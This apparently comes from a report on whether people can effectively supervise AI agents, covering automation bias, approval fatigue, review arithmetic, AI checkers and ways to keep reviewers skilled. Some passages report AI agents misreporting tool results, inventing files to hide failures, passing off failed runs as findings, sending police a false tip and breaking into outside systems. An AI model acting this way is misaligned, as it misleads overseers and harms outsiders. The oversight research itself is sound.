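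Experts also follow wrong AI suggestions, though less often than their less experienced colleagues. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays after seeing a rating that supposedly came from AI. Some of these ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists answered correctly about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

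### Complacency and approval fatigue

Automation-induced complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. When the system missed an engine fault, the constant-reliability group noticed it about 33% of the time, compared with about 82% for the other group.

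The first group seems to have learned to stop looking because performance was steady. But when people had only the engines to watch, they caught nearly all of the faults, so complacency depends on having other things to do. This matters for agents because their supervisors usually have other work, and the agents were often bought to save the supervisors' time.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve one request after another. The closest thorough measurements come from medicine, where software interrupts doctors with reminders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same patient visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of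 them were repeats. The study was observational, so patients who triggered many reminders may have differed in other ways.

A tired doctor who dismisses a reminder and a tired supervisor who approves an agent's request are both choosing the quickest way back to work. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Anthony Vance and colleagues, reports a three-week experiment with phone users that is a closer match to approval prompts. Participants had to install apps that displayed warnings about the permissions the apps requested, and they heeded the warnings less and less as the weeks passed.

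Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who approves more than nine in ten requests soon learns to expect to approve the next one, which is why their attention would fade. A direct test would plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and measure how many of them users still catch after several hours.

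### The handover on Air France flight 447

An unprepared supervisor is most vulnerable when an automated system suddenly hands over control. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became unreliable. The autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence.

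The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilots needed to push the nose down to recover, but never did so for long enough. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, and the captain returned to the cockpit soon after. The plane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

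The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude, and that the crew never understood that the plane had stalled. The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

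The copilots had full authority and every reason to pay attention, but they lacked the relevant expertise, situation awareness and time. Similarly, a supervisor with a stop button and a strong incentive to be careful may still fail if she does not know what has gone wrong.

Autopilots have prevented many accidents, and this one is not evidence that planes would be safer without them. Most office agents can stop and wait, which an aircraft in flight can't do. But an agent halfway through changing a live payment system may leave it in a state nobody planned for, and stopping the agent doesn't repair the system. The person who takes over then has to work out, while customers are trying to pay, what the agent has already done.

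### Whether overseeing an agent weakens the overseer

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues brought much of this research together in an argument about agents. They think today's agents fail to support human oversight and also make people worse at it. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents produce more than people can follow. A supervisor may have to keep track of an agent's plan, its reasoning, the tools it chose and what came back from them, all faster than anyone can read. Some of that record may be wrong, because agents can misreport what a tool returned or give reasons that didn't drive their actions.
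2. Supervising therefore becomes passive. People approve what the agent puts in front of them and use shortcuts to judge it, such as whether a summary reads fluently.
3. Passive supervision wears down the abilities it needs. People who rarely do the work, or think hard about it, lose the skill and vigilance to notice that something is off.
4. Systems trained on careless approvals may come to invite them. If a developer counts approvals as successes, training will favor whatever gets approved. Tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent produces more of them, and the next supervisor has even less reason to look closely.

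The evidence for these premises is uneven.

| Premise | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce too much to follow | Developers' accounts of working with coding agents | Research on mental overload |
| Supervising becomes passive | Developers' accounts, including shortcuts they use to judge code | Experiments on older automation |
| Passive supervision weakens people's abilities | Students understood code less well when an agent wrote it, but nobody has measured a lasting loss | Older automation and chatbots, with mixed results on lost skill |
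| Training on careless approvals invites more of them | No demonstration of the full loop, though agents have hidden failures in tests | Chatbot users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily |

The first two premises are fairly convincing. Developers describe being "cognitively distant" from code they have to review, and their accounts match what researchers have found with other machines. Working with several agents probably makes this worse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can reinforce one another's errors. A supervisor who sees three agents agree may mistake this for three independent checks.

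The third premise is plausible but less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that could simply reflect less effort at the time. The premise also depends on supervision being passive. Programmers have long learned by reviewing other people's code, and the customer support staff who chose which of an AI tool's suggestions to send seem to have learned from them. The paper's slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", is therefore too broad. People can lose ability when they stop thinking about the work, and an approval button makes that easy, but someone who investigates an agent's mistakes may become more skilled.

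The fourth premise is a hypothesis, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge by calling the loop "potential". The loop could arise without anyone intending it, because it is easier to record that a supervisor approved something than to record how carefully they checked it. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to notice and produce ones they tend to miss. In tests, agents have covered up failures by inventing files or replacing sources they couldn't open. But the loop requires developers to train on supervisors' approvals, so a developer that instead trains its agent on whether the refunds were correct would largely avoid it.

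### What the imagined scenarios can show

The 8,356 imagined scenarios from La Malfa and colleagues, described in the first section, look like further support. They classified 1,782 of the scenarios (21.3%) as "capability erosion", and in 1,420 of these, workers lost the habit of questioning and checking the agent rather than a practical skill. About 79% of the capability erosion scenarios had the second-lowest of four severity ratings. The largest category, at 30.6% of all scenarios, was erroneous actions by agents, and most of those scenarios had a person present who could have caught the error.

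To estimate how often people stop checking agents' work, researchers would need to observe many people working with agents. La Malfa and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of 2,078 job tasks and asked for up to five scenarios for each. Asking a model what could go wrong can produce the same failure many times, even if that failure is rare in practice.

The instructions also shaped the results. One heading in them was how people interact with agents, and 91% of the capability erosion scenarios fell under it. Different headings would probably have produced a different percentage. Each task counted equally, regardless of how many people do it. The model learned from published text, so it may have repeated worries that people often write about. A second model rated the scenarios' originality at only 1.8 out of 5.

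That workers found the scenarios plausible doesn't solve this problem, because a plausible event can still be rare. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading the shares as estimates of real frequency. The scenarios are more useful as a checklist. A company could go through the ones for its own jobs and ask which it would notice.

### Three objections and the replies

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues respond to is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent authorize actions and so must keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference from search engines is real, but people can adapt to some extent. In the 1993 experiment, volunteers whose automatic system varied in reliability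 kept checking it. Supervisors may likewise learn to be careful with agents that fail often and visibly, but not with an agent that makes one serious mistake a year.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools for showing people what an agent did and why are part of the answer. These tools won't solve the problem alone, because an explanation helps only someone with the knowledge and energy to examine it, and a convincing but wrong one can make people trust the agent more. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in several fields, describes how detailed explanations can overload doctors and push them toward shortcuts. A clearer screen would help the refund supervisor see which records the agent used, but she would still have to meet her manager's five-minute deadline.

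The most ambitious objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that they no longer need close supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that some failures are unavoidable because users want conflicting things. They also doubt that training on people's preferences can produce such alignment, since the ratings would come from the same users whose judgment is declining.

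Oversight can get worse while results get better. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong and an alert supervisor catches 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 actions, 20 are wrong and 4 of those get past her. A better agent gets only 0.2% wrong, but she becomes complacent and catches only 30% of the errors. Now 2 actions in 1,000 are wrong and on average 1.4 get past her, so customers are better off even though she is a much worse supervisor. However, the remaining errors may be more serious or harder to spot. And if the company responds to the agent's success by giving it ten times as much work, about 14 errors get past her instead of 4.

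## Deployment pace: whether human supervision can keep up

Whether people can keep supervising agents depends on which grows faster, the agents' output or the capacity to check it. A company can double its agents' output in an afternoon by paying for more computing. Its checking capacity grows more slowly because it depends on hiring, better review tools and greater expertise, and new experts take years to train. Suppose output doubles every year while checking capacity grows by 20% a year. A company that could check everything at the start could check 60% of the output after one year, 36% after two and 22% after three.

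It isn't necessarily a problem if people read a smaller share of the agents' work. If the agents also make fewer mistakes, fewer may reach customers. That depends on how fast the error rate falls and how many errors the reviewers catch.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the ticket company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, and ten reviewers split the checking, at two minutes per action. Each reviewer then spends six hours and forty minutes a day on it. If 1% of the actions are wrong and the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 4 of the 20 daily errors get through.

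The company then triples the agents' output without hiring anyone. The reviewers still have time for only 2,000 actions, so nobody reads the other 4,000, which contain 40 errors. The reviewers also miss 4 errors in the actions they do read, so 44 of the 60 errors now get through, eleven times as many as before.

Making the agent more accurate would not fully offset the expansion. If it made a third as many mistakes per action, it would make 20 a day, the same number as before the expansion, but about 15 would go uncaught instead of 4 because most would now be in work that nobody reads.

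In general, if agents take *N* actions with error rate *e*, and reviewers can check only *R* of them and catch a share *c* of the errors they see, *e*(*N* − *cR*) errors get through. The table applies this formula to other responses the company might consider.

| Situation | Errors per day | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 actions, ten reviewers | 20 | 4 |
| 6,000 actions, ten reviewers | 60 | 44 |
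| Same, with a third of the error rate | 20 | 15 |
| Same, with an eleventh of the error rate | 5 | 4 |
| 6,000 actions, thirty reviewers, original error rate | 60 | 12 |

The reviewers could also check all 6,000 actions at forty seconds each. This would work better than reading a third of them properly if the reviewers still caught more than about 27% of the errors. They might catch that share of wrong amounts or misspelled names, but not of mistakes that take a minute to look up, and attention suffers when people rush through thousands of approvals.

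Aiming review at the riskiest actions usually works better. Suppose 1,500 of the 6,000 actions are payments or changes to live systems, and these contain 45 of the 60 errors. If the reviewers check all 1,500 and use their remaining time on 500 routine actions, about 23 errors get through instead of 44. Most of the 23 are in routine work, where they probably do less harm.

This depends on sorting the actions correctly. A dangerous action that the company has labeled routine has a one-in-nine chance of review. Risky actions may also take longer to check. If they take four minutes each, the reviewers have time for only 1,000 of them, and 36 errors get through.

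### What the fastest adopters report

Companies that develop AI agents are also among their heaviest users, especially for writing software. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share passed 90% in September, and TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) puts the increase in output at 45 times. Anthropic disclosed the 90% figure in its October filing to go public, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

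These figures measure the amount of code, not its value. Anthropic warned that even the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The jump from 8 to 45 within a few months is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

For reviewers, however, the amount of code matters. If an engineer spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take four hours, and reading 45 times as much would take more than 22. If the 45-fold figure is even roughly right, people at Anthropic can't be reading all the new code as closely as they used to.

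The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on Anthropic's output. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing a change takes 80% of the total time and reviewing it takes 20%, making the writing instant would make the whole process only five times faster. To go faster than that, a company has to speed up the review or skip some of it.

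Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, based on Claude, that reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is an improvement, since engineers had missed those bugs, but most of the bugs would still have got through. The result also doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

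The company also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago. This could mean that Claude has improved, or that busy engineers are looking less closely. Many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, though not all agree. One employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

People can sometimes check an agent's results without reading its work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Reading 800 fixes at fifteen minutes each would take 200 hours, but engineers can use a log of how often the error occurs to check whether the fixes worked, though not whether any of them broke something else.

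Google DeepMind describes a larger role for people. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI writes most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure measures human involvement rather than review, so it presumably includes changes where an engineer only told the agent what to build. The other 12% may still have had a human reviewer.

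Agents also write a great deal of code outside the companies that develop them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produces 2.6 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week on the code-sharing site GitHub. Checking each commit for two minutes would take nearly 2,200 people working full time, though many probably belong to hobby projects that need no review.

None of these figures measures how many faults get past reviewers. They make it likely that people read a smaller share of the code, or read it faster, but not that the software has become worse.

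### Whether the checker still has to be an expert

Companies could manage with fewer expert reviewers if agents rarely made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested this indirectly by giving AI models its own staff's work. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for employees.

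The two best models met 65% of those requirements on average in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgment.

One failure shows why the checker needed to know the field. A model running a pilot experiment on other AI models gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who knew only how to read a chart could have accepted that conclusion, but a researcher who had set up such experiments would probably suspect the settings.

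In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still fell short, with none of six meeting the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a company can't rely on benchmark scores to decide how much checking an agent needs.

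The tests covered one small organization that mostly does research, and its own staff set the standard. An agent that handles refunds may need less expert checking. Epoch has also stopped testing models on making basic charts, because a model usually gets them right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This suggests that the need for expert checking will end one task at a time. The results are good evidence that research and other work that requires judgment still need expert checking.

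### Mistakes that nobody sees for months

Checks can also fail because they come too late. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer.

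Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had evidently thought about dangerous actions but had not foreseen this one.

On September 28, Anthropic found the tip in its test logs, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when the company told them on October 7. They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

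The tip did no known damage to an investigation, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But a spam filter prevented the harm, not a supervisor. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. In effect, it chose to slow down until supervision caught up, which is easier with a test than with a service that customers use every day.

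A delay in detecting a fault leads to more mistakes as an agent's output grows. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day takes 144,000 in 72 days. If a fault affects one action in a thousand and goes unnoticed for that long, the company has 144 mistakes to correct. At 6,000 actions a day, the same delay leaves 432.

An earlier search by Anthropic shows how hard it is to look back through that much work. An AI agent carried out the search and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a setup error connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of records. The company came across those records in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

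It then searched about 481 million records of model activity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. People could not have done this review, since at two minutes per record it would take about 150 years of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents doesn't show how many unknown ones the search would miss.

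### Waiting until supervision works

One response is to hold back deployment, or expand it in stages, until a company has shown that its supervision works. Green's proposal to reverse the burden of proof for government algorithms follows the same logic. The ticket company could keep its agents at 2,000 actions a day, measure how many errors get through, and raise the limit only while that number stays acceptable.

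Checking a sample of actions is practical for common mistakes. If reviewers check *n* actions and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one action in 1,000 is seriously wrong, they need to check 3,000 actions without finding a serious error, which takes the ten reviewers a day and a half. For one in 100,000, they need to check 300,000, which takes about 150 working days. Both figures assume that reviewers recognize every serious error they see.

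By the end of those 150 days, the company would probably be using a different model. Anthropic's leading model in Epoch's test changed from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 between the October and November reports. A new version may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one didn't, so each update makes some of the evidence out of date. A company could keep the proven version for longer, but it would miss improvements.

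Delaying deployment can also let more errors through. Suppose the staff who previously handled refunds made mistakes in 3% of them, and nobody checked their work. They would make 60 mistakes in a day's 2,000 refunds, compared with 4 for the supervised agents. Each day of delay would then mean 56 more mistakes for customers. A fair test therefore compares supervised agents with the people they would replace, rather than requiring zero errors.

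The case for waiting is strongest when mistakes are serious and hard to undo, and weak when customers can easily spot and reverse them. The ticket company could reasonably let an agent start tomorrow on questions about train times, but wait months before letting it send 4,000 payments at once.

### Leaving the pace to competition and liability

Others would let each company decide how fast to deploy agents and make it pay for any damage they cause, because the company knows its own work better than a regulator does and customers can leave if the service gets worse. Klarna, for example, began hiring people for customer service again after quality fell, though no law required it to.

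In the review example, suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour, so each two-minute check costs $1. Checking all 6,000 actions takes thirty reviewers and costs $6,000 a day, and 12 errors get through. Checking 2,000 costs $2,000, and 44 errors get through. Checking fewer actions saves $4,000 but lets through 32 more errors, so it saves the company money overall if each error costs less than $125.

Suppose the average error does $500 of harm. A company that had to pay for all of it would check everything. But if only one victim in five notices and claims compensation, the average error costs the company $100, and it saves money by checking less. This saves the company $4,000 a day but causes $16,000 in additional harm, most of which falls on its customers and others.

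A careful company also has to compete with rivals that make this choice. It spends $4,000 a day more than they do, and customers can't see the difference until something goes wrong. Managers may respond by pressing reviewers to work faster. In an imagined scenario, the consulting firm Deloitte suggests watching for approval speed becoming the main measure of performance, because human review can then turn into a rubber stamp. Deloitte also warns that quality and safety checks can lapse when companies reward whoever builds agents fastest. Both warnings fit the incentives in the example.

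The Philadelphia case shows another weakness of relying on liability. The police were not Anthropic's customers, so they could not switch to another provider. They also didn't know about the tip for 81 days, so they could not have complained about it during that time. Liability puts little pressure on a company when victims never find out or can't tell which company's agent was responsible.

AI developers face a version of this problem, but no single regulator oversees them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic argues a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. The company instead proposes a verifiable way for several laboratories in different countries to slow down together. Anthropic profits from developing quickly in the meantime, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

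The argument is much weaker for an ordinary business that wants to use agents. Ticket companies in one country mostly compete with each other under the same law, so requiring all of them to check large payments would put none at a disadvantage. Such rules can still arrive late, as with the postponed European duties. Competition and liability seem good enough for visible, minor mistakes, but common minimum rules make more sense where the harm is serious, is hidden or falls on outsiders.

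### Letting AI do most of the checking

AI systems can check work as fast as agents produce it. Suppose the ticket company adds an AI checker that reads all 6,000 daily actions. It flags 70% of the 60 errors and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct actions. That gives the ten reviewers 339 actions to examine, or about eleven hours of work between them. If they confirm every real error among these and spend their remaining time on a random sample of the unflagged actions, about 14 errors get through instead of 44.

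The company would probably be better off with such a checker, even though it misses nearly a third of the errors. At the volumes Anthropic reports, some AI checking is hard to avoid because most of the work would otherwise go unchecked.

The main difficulty is that the agent and the checker may make the same mistakes. If a person misses 20% of errors and an AI checker misses 30%, together they miss 6% if their mistakes are unrelated. If the person also overlooks half of the errors that the checker misses, together they miss 15%. In the storm refund example, a checker that used the same table of canceled trains as the agent would approve all 300 payments to people who had exchanged their tickets.

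A checker may also be too lenient toward work like its own. Hong found that the models in Epoch's test preferred their own output to better work by people. Using a model from another developer might reduce this problem, but models trained on much of the same text can still miss the same errors. Giving the checker different information, such as the table of exchanges, may help more.

Someone then has to check the AI checker's work. A second AI could do this, but someone would have to check its work too. People can instead read a random sample of the actions the first checker did not flag. In the example, the reviewers have time to read about 1,660 of these a day and would find about four errors in them. After a week, they could estimate roughly how many errors the checker misses and see what kind they are.

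They would learn little from a sample of this size about a disastrous mistake that happens once in a million actions. For actions that could cause one, the company still needs human approval beforehand, a limit on what the agent can do, or both. It can also compare results with records that neither AI system produced, such as bank statements and customer complaints.

AI checking seems the most promising way to handle large volumes of ordinary work, provided that people sample it and keep control of actions that are hard to undo. A company then needs fewer reviewers, but they have to meet a higher standard because they have to find the errors that the AI missed.

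## Preserving the ability to supervise: practice, staffing and design

Reviewers who look for errors that an AI checker missed need more skill but get less practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents can wear people down, and they list measures that might prevent this. Developers would have to build some of these measures into the agent, and employers would have to organize the rest.

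| Type of measure | Examples | Mainly a task for |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's; the agent waits for verification before a risky step | Developers |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; review of related actions as one batch | Developers |
| Monitoring of supervision | Planted errors; records of review times and rejections | Developers |
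| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in spotting fluent but wrong output | Employers |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts | Employers |
| Role design | Expert reviewers who gain nothing by approving | Employers |

The paper doesn't test these proposals, some of which are new. The limited evidence comes mostly from aviation, medicine and laboratory experiments.

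### Regular work without the machine

Airlines have dealt with fading skills for longer than most employers. The US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. It warned that constant use of the autopilot could make them slower to recover an aircraft in trouble.

The FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, at least occasionally for a whole departure or arrival. The captain decides when, based on the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The agency advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

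The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) warns that passing the standard hand-flown exercises may not show how pilots would cope with a surprise, because they know many of the exercises well. The agency suggests testing pilots with unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance systems.

Neither document is binding, but US federal regulations require airline pilots to repeat certain exercises in a full flight simulator every 24 months. These include flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall, both of which the copilots of Air France flight 447 failed to do. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, found that some airlines required full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

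Aviation is a sensible model, but other employers can't learn from it how much practice is enough. The FAA based its recommendations on studies of accidents and incidents, which can more easily show that pilots lacked a skill than how many hours of practice would have preserved it. RASG-PA's safety advisory *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) cites a survey of 5,650 respondents whose overall view was that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, but this is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

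The ticket company could follow the same pattern. Its programmers would trace some faults themselves when the workload allows, and once or twice a year each would have to find an unfamiliar fault without the agent. The exercise should test reasoning more than typing, since the FAA links pilots' errors in abnormal situations to weak cognitive skills.

Medicine has a newer precedent in the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's recommendations, published in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. The society recommends that doctors be competent in endoscopy without AI before they use it, and that clinics monitor results such as detection rates before, during and after they introduce it. A clinic might also need a period without the software to see how well its doctors do unaided, and could stop using it if results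 get worse.

The society found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence, so these recommendations rest on expert opinion. More than 90% of voting experts agreed with the two recommendations on competence and monitoring. Measuring performance before introducing AI is still worth copying, because it takes little effort and a company can't do it afterward.

### Jobs and tasks for beginners

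Practice preserves the skills of people who already have them, but those people eventually leave and need replacements. At the rates in the earlier model of a profession, a company with 25 senior programmers loses one a year and has to hire two juniors a year to replace her. A protected junior post is one that the company fills for this reason, even if an agent could do the work for less.

Junior staff also need work they can learn from. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026), an article from the consulting firm BCG, describes how the oil company Shell requires juniors to frame a problem and produce a first analysis on their own before using AI to refine it. The article reports that these juniors ask better questions and progress faster toward independent work. This is weak evidence because the article gives no figures or comparison group,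 but it fits the experiments in which people who did the work themselves understood it better.

Goel and colleagues also recommend structured apprenticeships but give no results for them. An apprenticeship would at least reserve some of an expert's time for teaching. The open-source mentors described earlier were running out of time to teach.

It is unclear when beginners should start using AI. Mori and colleagues considered whether trainee endoscopists should use it from the beginning or only after learning the basics, but made no recommendation because there was so little evidence.

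### Making people think before they approve

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to stop people from accepting an AI's suggestions too readily. For each pictured meal, 199 participants recruited online had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, and in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient.

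In the simpler designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three "cognitive forcing" designs, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The researchers also tested people without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
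| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, the forcing designs helped people resist its suggestion, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the simpler ones. That difference could be chance, but the forcing designs may have led people to reject some good suggestions. They therefore make most sense where accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

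People also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort. Similarly, in Balepur and colleagues' programming experiment, students who used the agent understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. Those who accepted its edits automatically tended to understand the least. A developer that designs its agent to satisfy users will probably remove the friction that supervisors need.

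Buçinca and colleagues ran a session of about 15 minutes with an easy task, so their results don't show whether the effect would last through months of daily use. People might learn to click through a forcing prompt the way they click through other prompts.

Supervisors of agents could still adapt the idea to their work. Before opening the list of storm refunds, the ticket company's supervisor could write down roughly how many passengers she expects on it and which groups the company doesn't owe. If she writes "people who exchanged their tickets", she has a reason to look for them on the list. This is harder to do for a thousand lines of code, but a programmer could note the likely cause of a fault before reading the agent's explanation.

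Delays are easy to add, but a 30-second wait before each of 200 approvals takes up 100 minutes of a reviewer's day, so delays are practical only for risky actions.

For routine actions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouped review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. The supervisor is interrupted less and can see how related actions fit together. But the 4,000 storm refunds were also a single group, and their number made the mistake easy to miss. A group needs to be small enough to read, or sorted so that unusual cases come first. Simpler output may also help, since the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment understood their code better when the agent had written it simply.

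### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also propose compulsory breaks, shared shifts for long jobs, and rotation between tasks or between aided and unaided versions of the same task. One advantage is that these don't depend on tired supervisors noticing their own fatigue.

A 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy offers some support for rotating reviewers between monitoring and manual work. Volunteers in a flight simulation at first noticed few of the engine faults that an automatic system missed. After they monitored the engines manually for ten minutes, they noticed more once the automation resumed. A reviewer who processes some refunds by hand in the middle of the day might benefit in the same way and would also get practice. But the experiment took place in a laboratory over a few sessions, so it is only weak evidence of what would work in an office over a year.

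The old finding that people can watch a quiet display for only about half an hour suggests that breaks should help. It doesn't show how long those breaks should be for someone reading an agent's work, because that work is more varied than a quiet display.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

An employer can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's work. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could prompt a break, a rotation or more training.

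Suppose the ticket company plants one false refund a day among the 200 actions that a reviewer checks. After 20 working days she has caught 12 of the 20, or 60%. A rough 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.6 ± 0.21

so it could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. If she catches 15 the next month, the company can't tell whether she has improved or was just luckier. To estimate her rate to within five percentage points, it would need about 370 planted errors, which at one a day takes a year and a half.

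The method gives a much more precise estimate for a whole team. If ten reviewers get 20 planted errors each and together catch 120 of the 200, the interval for the team's average catch rate runs from about 53% to 67%.

A catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. If the reviewer found 24 real errors that month and catches 60%, there were probably about 40 in total and she missed about 16. Because the catch rate is based on only 20 planted errors, the number she missed could be as low as 5 or as high as 38.

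The planted errors have to be rare. If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, the reviewer already sees about two errors a day, and one more should not change how she works. Twenty in one afternoon would make her more alert, so the company would overestimate her usual performance. The software also has to block any false refund she approves. Most importantly, the company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. If nobody realized that exchanged tickets cause wrong refunds, no test would include that error.

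### Surveillance and working to the metric

Singapore's guidance recommends tracking review times and rejection rates, which are easier to collect because the software records them anyway. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for changes over time. Attention may be slipping if reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, if reviewers spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But a reviewer may also get faster because she knows the work better, so these patterns are a reason to investigate, for example with planted errors, but they don't prove that she has stopped reading.

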